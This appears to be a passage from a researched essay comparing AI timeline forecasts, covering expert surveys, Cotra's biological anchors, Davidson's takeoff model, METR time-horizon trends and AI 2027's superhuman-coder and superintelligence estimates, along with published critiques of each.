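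The 2023 and 2026 questions asked about different levels of automation, so the 14-year difference between the answers doesn't measure how far experts moved their forecast forward. The 2023 question required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2026 question required AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, so AI could meet it without being able to do the hardest tenth. Many of the roles in that 90% are physical, though, and one respondent would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

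The respondents also differ. People who expect AGI in the distant future have less reason to work in AI safety, and the summit's organisers chose whom to invite. Still, some of the gap probably reflects real developments in AI. Ord notes in an essay for Forethought that researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which covered a similar population. Working out how much of the 14-year gap is due to each cause would require asking both groups the same question.

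People outside AI safety now expect early dates too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. This is useful evidence of what officials are preparing for, but weaker evidence of how AI will develop, since most of them presumably rely on the same forecasts as everyone else.

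### A confident estimate and the case for broad ones

Clark is more specific than most of these respondents. In May 2026 Clark gave a chance of 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Clark's figure for 2027 was 30%.

The argument is that most AI research is laborious engineering and that AI has become very good at it. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published papers' results from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic asks its models to speed up a small training program, which a person needs four to eight hours to make four times as fast. Its best model made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI did less well at improving a small language model through further training,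 scoring 25–28% against 51% for versions that human researchers had tuned.

Clark did not forecast an earlier date because AI had not yet produced a radical new idea of its own. There were some promising signs in mathematics and computer science, but Clark suspected that these fields might be unusually suited to AI. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 reduce the concern about creativity but do little to show whether AI can be as creative in other fields. Most of Clark's evidence also comes from tasks with a clear score, whereas deciding which research question to pursue has none.

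Clark adds that if this hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the miss will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency" in current methods. That seems too strong, because a 60% estimate leaves a 40% chance of a miss, and an ordinary delay of a year or two would be enough to cause one. Clark's estimate also doesn't conflict with the METR panel's 20%, because AI could do research without people and still not triple the pace of progress, for instance if experiments have to wait for chips.

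Ord thinks that hardly anyone should be confident about a narrow range of dates, because well-informed people disagree and the experts are themselves unsure. Someone who is sure of a few particular years has to believe that nearly everyone who disagrees is seeing things less clearly, and Ord sees no good grounds for that. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each gave a probability distribution for when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that averaging the three would give a decent forecast. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that in the period to 2030 progress will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

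Preparations should therefore cover several possible arrival dates. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. So writing the book can still be worthwhile, even though governments should also prepare for transformative AI to arrive much sooner.

Averaging over experts works well when their errors point in different directions, but it does not help when they all make the same error. Forethought records that the average predicted wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The forecasters' later predictions imply that a broad distribution built from expert opinion at the start of that period would have been centred far too late.

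### How past forecasts have fared

We can already check some older forecasts about particular jobs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They graded 27 as too optimistic and left the other four open. The list isn't a fair sample, since seven of the 27 came from Tesla's chief executive and they compiled it to show how often early demonstrations mislead people. Still, it includes predictions from carmakers and AI researchers who knew the technology well.

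Their other example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that people should stop training new ones. By 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. There could be a shortage however well AI reads scans, because radiologists also have to discuss their findings with other doctors, and medicine is slow to adopt anything that might harm patients. The example suggests that a forecaster who looks only at test results will expect jobs to disappear sooner than they do.

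AI has improved much faster at work it can practise easily. Clark reports that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. A computer can quickly check whether a repair works, whereas a self-driving company has to send cars out on real roads. The self-driving record is therefore stronger evidence against an early date for cheap robots than against Clark's forecast, which concerns work done on computers. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later between 2023 and early 2026, while Erdil's moved earlier.

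## Forecasts from computing power: Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

A survey can give a date for transformative AI without explaining how AI will get there. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to explain this by tracking computing power, which is much easier to measure than data or ideas. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) reports that the computation used for AI had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, compared with a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of algorithms since 2012. Cotra asked when a developer would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies, put to work wherever that was profitable, would raise world economic growth about tenfold. In 2023 Davidson extended the method to ask how long takeoff would last.

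### How much computation training would take

Researchers count computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) compared such a model with the human brain, the one generally intelligent system we know of. She made the comparison in several ways, which she called biological anchors.

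The main anchors start from the brain's speed, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She guessed that a model built with 2020 methods would be less efficient and need ten times as much computation. If it resembled the neural networks of the time, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and need to train on about 10¹³ examples.

The last ingredient is the horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. For predicting the next word this is about a second, but for learning a profession it could be years. The calculation is then

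training computation = FLOP per second × horizon length in seconds × number of examples

With a horizon of 32 seconds, this gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹³, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values and got a median of 10³¹ FLOP. With a horizon of one year, each example takes about a million times as much computation.

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
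|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model as fast as the brain, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
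| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor suggests | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor's estimate looks too low. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft program that cost about $1 million. If that were enough, Cotra reasoned, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least made a fortune from something close to one. She therefore ruled out the lowest values and gave the anchor little weight.

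The evolution anchor is at the other extreme. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than our evolving ancestors performed in one second. But AI could already recognise objects using vastly less computation than evolution had needed to produce animals that can. Cotra concluded that there was a 90% chance that transformative AI could be trained with as much computation as evolution used, or less.

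### When someone could afford it

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She also set limits on how far prices could fall and algorithms could improve.

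Effective compute combines the three trends by adjusting the computation in a training run for better algorithms. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as they were in 2020, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP counts as 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute.

A rough calculation for 2040 shows how this gives a probability. By then spending has doubled seven and a half times, to about $180 billion. AlphaStar's developers got about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and twenty years of falling prices multiply that by 256, so $180 billion buys about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithms have also become 256 times as efficient, effective compute is about 10³³ FLOP. That is above the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors but below those of the others. The probability for 2040 is the share of the anchors' weighted, combined distribution that lies below 10³³ FLOP.

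Repeating this for every year gave an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to Epoch AI. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. A developer who could afford the computation might still lack the right data, but someone might also find a cheaper method. Cotra thought these possibilities roughly cancelled out. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that the results were close to her overall view at the time.

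Cotra's forecast depended heavily on her inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares her three sets of inputs. The conservative set gave a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of 2090, while the aggressive set gave a 45% chance and a median of 2040. She named horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty, since it alone moves the compute requirement from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. The growth rate of effective compute matters just as much, because an error in it compounds every year.

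### Davidson's feedback loops

In Cotra's model, progress follows trends set in advance. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* lets AI change those trends. In each step of his simulation, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI then does those tasks in software and chip research alongside people, which improves algorithms and hardware. Investors who see what AI can do spend more on training and research. These changes raise effective compute in the next step, so AI can do a larger share of tasks. Diminishing returns to research effort weaken this feedback.

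Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mainly measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year, whether or not they do. Davidson separately estimates the later period from human level to superintelligence.

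Davidson's best guess was that training AI capable of 100% automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI capable of 20%, and he considered any gap from about 10 times to a billion times plausible. One argument for a narrow gap is that chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20% of our tasks however well we trained them, yet human brains have only about three times as many synapses. Training a network three times as large on three times as much data takes only about ten times the computation.

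But that comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI may be much better at some tasks than others. It does well where data is plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm, so it might be able to do 20% of the economy's tasks long before it can do the rest. Davidson points out that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly in farming, with machines that were far from able to do all of them.

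### Crossing the gap: a worked example

If effective compute grew at a constant rate, the time needed to cross the gap would be

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth factor)

At fivefold growth a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years to close. It closes sooner if growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson expected growth of more than fivefold a year during this period and thought it could reach a hundredfold. The table divides the gap into four tenfold steps. Its intermediate growth rates and even spacing of automation are illustrative.

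| Share of tasks AI can do | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 5 times | 1.4 |
| 40% to 60% | 10 times | 1.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 30 times | 0.7 |
| 80% to 100% | 100 times | 0.5 |
| Whole gap | | 3.6 |

With the same growth rates, a gap of 100 would take 1.8 years to cross and a gap of 100 million would take 7.2. The crossing time therefore depends heavily on the width of the gap, even when AI is speeding up its own development. That feedback makes the crossing about 1.6 times as fast in this example and about 2.5 times as fast in Davidson's full simulation.

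### Davidson's results

The simulation's best-guess inputs gave AGI in about 2043. Assuming AGI arrives this century, Davidson put the chance that AI would go from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it at about 25% in under one year, 50% in under three years, and 80% in under ten years. AI could therefore improve without any sudden jump and still make this transition within four years.

He expected superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, less than a year after that, unless people chose to go slower. The main reason is how many copies of the AGI a company could then run as AI researchers. If training AGI takes 10³² FLOP over four months, and running each copy takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a tenth of the training chips could then run about 100 million copies. Around 2020, doubling the efficiency of AI software took perhaps 40,000 researcher-years.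 Even if it takes a hundred times as many by then, the copies could do the work in a few weeks, assuming that duplicated effort and a shortage of chips for experiments didn't slow them down, which is a big assumption.

These dates refer to what AI could do. Davidson thought its actual use across the economy would take about ten years to grow from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because of regulation, caution and resistance from workers.

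The model has 16 main inputs and about 50 others, and Davidson ran it many times, drawing each input's value at random from a range. He thought the width of the gap probably mattered most. The total difficulty of AGI matters too, partly because it limits how wide the gap can be. His median requirement for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to 10³¹ raises the chance of a crossing in under a year from 25% to 40%. He found it hard to get a crossing of more than ten years unless the requirement was at least 10³⁸.

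Changing most of the other inputs moves the dates but doesn't remove the acceleration. The acceleration disappears if extra researchers add almost nothing to progress, if the tasks AI can't do hold back nearly everything else, or if all the inputs are set to conservative values.

In the simulation, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years, for a given difficulty of AGI. When takeoff is short, AI that can help much with research arrives only shortly before AGI, so it has less time to speed up progress. Other things equal, a forecaster who expects a slow takeoff should therefore expect AGI sooner.

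### Disputed anchors

Yudkowsky argued that nobody can get a good estimate by averaging guesses about a process they don't understand, and that a new kind of AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) defends this criticism, using the evolution anchor as an example. More than 90% of that anchor's computation comes from nematodes (tiny worms). Their computation has no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent, so including it should make us suspicious of the rest of the method.

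The post responds to Scott Alexander, who argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. If we keep only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the forecast hardly changes. So the worms barely affect the result, but the estimate of the brain's speed still matters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put that speed at 10²⁰ FLOP a second or more. In Cotra's formula, if the brain is 100,000 times as fast, the network has 100,000 times as many parameters and needs about 10,000 times as many examples, so the training requirement rises about a billionfold.

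Horizon length is no more reliable. A researcher at Epoch AI tentatively concluded in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* that we can't use it in practice to estimate training requirements. Horizon length is hard to measure, and trainers can save computation by teaching easier tasks first.

Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting bounds, as the title of his *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* suggests. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, and researchers may first find a method that needs less computing power. The date by which brute force would probably work is therefore a loose upper limit. Setting that limit seems the best use of the anchors, though it gives little reason to treat 2050 as the middle of the range. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that if existing methods would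 take until the 2050s, people would probably invent better ones before then.

### What counts as 20%, and what holds up the rest

Davidson admits that there is no straightforward way to measure the share of tasks AI could readily do. In 2023 he thought it was below 1%, because AI was adding less than $100 billion a year to the economy, whereas AI that could do 20% of tasks could readily add about $10 trillion. But revenue lags behind ability, sometimes by years, and companies may use their best AI for research before they sell it. So an observer might not learn that AI had passed 20% until takeoff was well under way.

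The starting point also depends on which tasks are counted. AI research is probably easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it should be doing more than 20% of AI research. If we measure from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, the chance that the transition takes under three years falls from 50% to about 30%. Three years is therefore not a general estimate of how long AI takes to go from useful to fully capable.

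Another objection is that the last few tasks could hold up all the others. Davidson built this into the model with a standard economic formula, in which a parameter called ρ sets how easily plentiful inputs can make up for scarce ones. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a share s of the work and the rest stays fixed, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − s)^(1/ρ)

Davidson used a ρ of −0.5, based on similar cases in economics. At that value, automating half the work raises output at most fourfold, however many AIs are running, and automating 90% raises it at most a hundredfold.

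He once took this as a reason to expect slow progress, but changed his mind because AI that can do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research and attract a lot of money, so AI would soon be able to do the remaining 10%. This argument is good when better AI could learn the missing tasks, but much weaker when researchers are waiting for chips or for a training run to finish.

### How the forecasts looked by late 2026

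Cotra's forecast can't have failed yet, because AI has not raised world growth tenfold and she gave only an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. Her inputs are easier to check. Alexander uses a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who found from Epoch AI's data that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, so they largely foresaw the boom in data centres. But algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3 times. That difference, longer training runs and some smaller errors explain why effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

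Correcting that error brings the medium-horizon anchor's date forward from 2041 to 2031. The anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 3 × 10¹¹ times GPT-3's 10²³, and growing by that factor takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold a year but about 11 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Putting the newer figures into Davidson's model moves its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

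Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her estimate came mostly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, which leave more room for improvement, than on easy ones like matching the 2012 program. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did and gave a median for AGI of 2030 or earlier. He also criticised her for using single values for algorithmic progress and prices, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

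Neither Cotra's nor Davidson's model counted the computation that AI systems do while answering. Since 2024, developers have improved results by increasing this as well as training computation. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* estimates that GPT-5 used no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. It treats this shift as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the gain is large but can't continue for many orders of magnitude because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Either way, training computation has become a less complete measure of what AI can do than it was in 2020.

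The evidence on horizon length favours the anchors that require less compute. Cotra defines the horizon as the time until feedback during training, which is different from the length of task a model can finish. The short-horizon anchor therefore allows for models that learn mostly from quick feedback and then manage much longer tasks. Alexander says the anchor of seconds is ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and is still not AGI, but this treats the horizon as task length. If anything, the fact that AI can do hours of skilled work after far less than 10³¹ FLOP of training suggests that very long horizons were unnecessary for that kind of work.

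In Davidson's model, investors recognise AI's potential around 2034, and spending then rises much faster. The boom in data centres shows that this happened years earlier. AI also sped up AI research sooner than the model predicted. Davidson expected AI to be speeding up AI research by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI made overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast in October 2026, which is already near the top of that range.

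If AI was at the 20% mark in late 2026, Davidson's central estimate would put full automation of cognitive work around the end of 2029. But Anthropic is one company in the field that AI automates most easily, so its speed-up may be weak evidence about the rest of the economy. If AI could do only 10% of the economy's tasks by late 2026, Davidson's three-year period had not yet begun.

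## AI 2027: extending task-length trends and adding up the gaps to superintelligence

Cotra and Davidson tracked the computing power behind AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tracks something closer to what AI can do, the length of the tasks it can finish. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI that can do all of the company's coding in March 2027. In the ending where the company races ahead, it has superintelligence by December. Two forecasts published with the scenario give the reasoning behind these dates. One extends the trend in task length until AI can replace a company's coders, and the other estimates how long the remaining steps to superintelligence would take.

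### How METR measures task length

METR gives AI and people the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Each AI attempts every task six times.

METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

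probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI succeeds half the time. METR found that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes b about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

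The horizon describes how hard a task is, and AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

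In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 revision gives almost the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but a shorter one for recent models: 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. Some of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. The revision lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper even though the models are the same.

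### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and answers that a computer can score. METR times people who have no background on the project, so they resemble new employees more than experienced ones. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the whole result is judged rather than just run through automatic tests. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean AI can do a professional's normal day of work.

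By 2026 the task set also had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable. The data were already thin in 2025. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, and the original set had only 14 tasks in that range.

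The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This probably explains some of the fast growth in task length between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025.

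In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites press coverage of the results, which reported that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model's horizon was about an hour in early 2025, so nearly all of this growth came after AI had passed the easy range Fithian describes.

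Models did much worse on tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predict when a company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition of the Automated Coder in later forecasts requires neither the 30-fold speed nor the 30-fold number of copies.

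Their simpler method starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and counts the doublings left before AI becomes a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, because they are tidier than real work and the people METR timed are not the best in the field. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks. He noted that METR's human testers had a horizon of about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at a lot of coding well before its horizon reaches ten years.

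They took 4.5 months as the current doubling time, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. If it stays constant, n doublings take 4.5n months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The dates below use working time, in which a year is 2,000 hours.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed | 10 years | 6 weeks |
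| Doublings from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Date with constant doublings | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Date if each doubling takes 10% less time | April 2028 | August 2027 |

Two smaller adjustments together add about three months. Lifland and Jurkovic allow four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract 1.2 months because companies have better models than they have released.

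Lifland's dates for constant and accelerating doublings differ by three years. He gave each case a 45% chance, with 10% for doublings that get slower. Yet his simulation's median in April 2025 was August 2027, earlier than either of his dates in the table, mainly because the simulation also includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research along the way. The next month he corrected several parts of the model, and the median moved to February 2029. Most of that change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

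### titotal's objection to the accelerating curve

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which criticizes the accelerating curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting length.

This makes the forecast oddly insensitive to how good AI is now. If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, Lifland's date would be more than two years later with constant doublings, but only four months later with accelerating ones. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters far more, and there is little evidence for it. If the reduction were 5%, his date would be June 2029, and at 15% it would be July 2027.

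Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons to expect acceleration. METR's doubling times had become shorter, though this rested on few models. And for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan a month's work already has most of the skills needed for longer projects. Lifland and Jurkovic added that AI better than people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon, or at least a huge one, which would require growth to become faster than exponential at some point.

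Lifland replies that the starting point can't be changed in isolation, because someone who thinks AI can manage only 15-second tasks should also think acceleration is less likely to have begun. His May 2025 revision, made before titotal's critique appeared, had the chance of acceleration rise as the horizon grows and put a range around the 10%. In December 2025, a disclaimer was added that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

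These replies are a fair argument that acceleration will happen eventually, but much weaker evidence that it had begun by 2025 or that 10% is about right. METR had compared several curves with its data up to March 2025, and a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, like Lifland's curve, reaches infinity at a fixed date. But the hyperbola METR tried has a different shape from Lifland's curve, so this doesn't rule his out.

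The newer data also don't yet show whether the trend is accelerating or is steady but faster than Lifland assumed. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon, its 80% horizon should be about eight hours. Eighteen months after March 2025, Lifland's accelerating curve gives seven hours, while constant doublings give four hours if they take 4.5 months and eight if they take 3.6. The difference should be obvious by December 2027, when the accelerating curve would give an 80% horizon of about nine months and the 3.6-month doublings would give less than a month.

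### Adding up the gaps to a superhuman coder

Lifland put more weight on another method, which is meant to list what METR's tasks leave out. It starts from the point when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that an expert can make good progress on in eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated that this would happen in 2026. They then estimated how long AI would take to cross each remaining gap at the 2024 pace of progress. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own estimates.

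| What AI still has to learn | Lifland, months | FutureSearch, months |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work with vague instructions and no tests to check against | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| The specific work of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Doing all this fast and cheaply enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
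| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and more than a third of the difference comes from work with vague instructions. Lifland allowed six months for this gap because he thought AI that could handle very long projects would find vague ones fairly easy. But he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly affected real work less than he expected. The judgement tasks METR added in 2026 suggest that the gap remained and that six months was probably too short.

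The real time is shorter than these totals because AI speeds up research as it crosses the gaps. The code for this step contained an error. In one example, it gave a speed-up of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, when the correct value was 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic reported in December 2025 that the error had made their median about nine months too early.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

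In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not increase after that. They add another milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, between the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and superintelligence. Its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher.

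For each gap, AI 2027 estimates how many years people would need to cross it without AI's help. It then divides that time by the speed-up from AI, which rises as AI crosses the gap.

| Gap | Years for humans alone | Speed-up at start and end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
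| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

In the middle row, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes 10 years of human research to build AI as good as the company's median researcher, and another 5 to reach a SAR. Total research effort therefore has to grow by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so effort has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to about 34, which accounts for the extra 19 years.

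At a constant speed-up of 25, those 19 years would take nine months. At 250 they would take less than one. Since the speed-up rises by the same percentage for each equal part of the gap, the time is

(19 / 25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) = 0.30 years

or 3.6 months. The result depends a lot on the five years that went into it. If the step from median researcher to SAR took ten years of human work instead, people would need 60 years for the next gap, and with AI it would take 11 months.

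The three gaps add up to about ten months, but the simulation's median is 13 months, which puts superintelligence in April 2028. The 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100, because the forecasters were so unsure of the human-only times. For the last gap, the 80% range for the human-only time is 2.4 years to a million years. The median forecast is therefore superintelligence within about a year, but there is also more than a 10% chance in the simulation that better software alone won't get there this century.

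### Where the speed-ups come from

A superhuman coder would make coding perhaps 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore looked for ways unlimited coding could save time or chips. A company could give all its chips to its most important project, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. It could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they wasted a run, and test more things at once. Multiplying their guesses for these gains gives 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

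The same approach implied that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would make AI progress 417 times as fast, which AI 2027 considered too high. It turned to surveys instead, and estimated that if every researcher worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, progress would be only 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers would multiply that speedup by 3, and making them all as good as the company's best would multiply it by another 2.5. AI 2027 then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, which left a speedup of about 26. A different survey, of five current and former employees of leading AI companies, led to an estimate of 24.

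The later speed-ups rest on even less evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there. The median answer was about six times faster, with a factor of 3.25 coming from choosing better experiments. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above a SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so they multiplied 25 by 10. This assumes that AI can become much better than the best people at choosing experiments, and that each step beyond them multiplies research speed by the same 3.25. They find this plausible because they see no sign that the best researchers are close to a limit, but nobody has data from above the human range.

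### The slowest task

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, is a stricter version of the limit that Davidson built into his model. If a share p of the work takes as long as before, the whole job can go at most 1/p times as fast. The objection is that if researchers spend a tenth of their time gathering data from people, and AI can't speed that up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. For a speed-up of 250, the part AI can't speed up would have to be less than 0.4% of the work, or about ten minutes in a 40-hour week.

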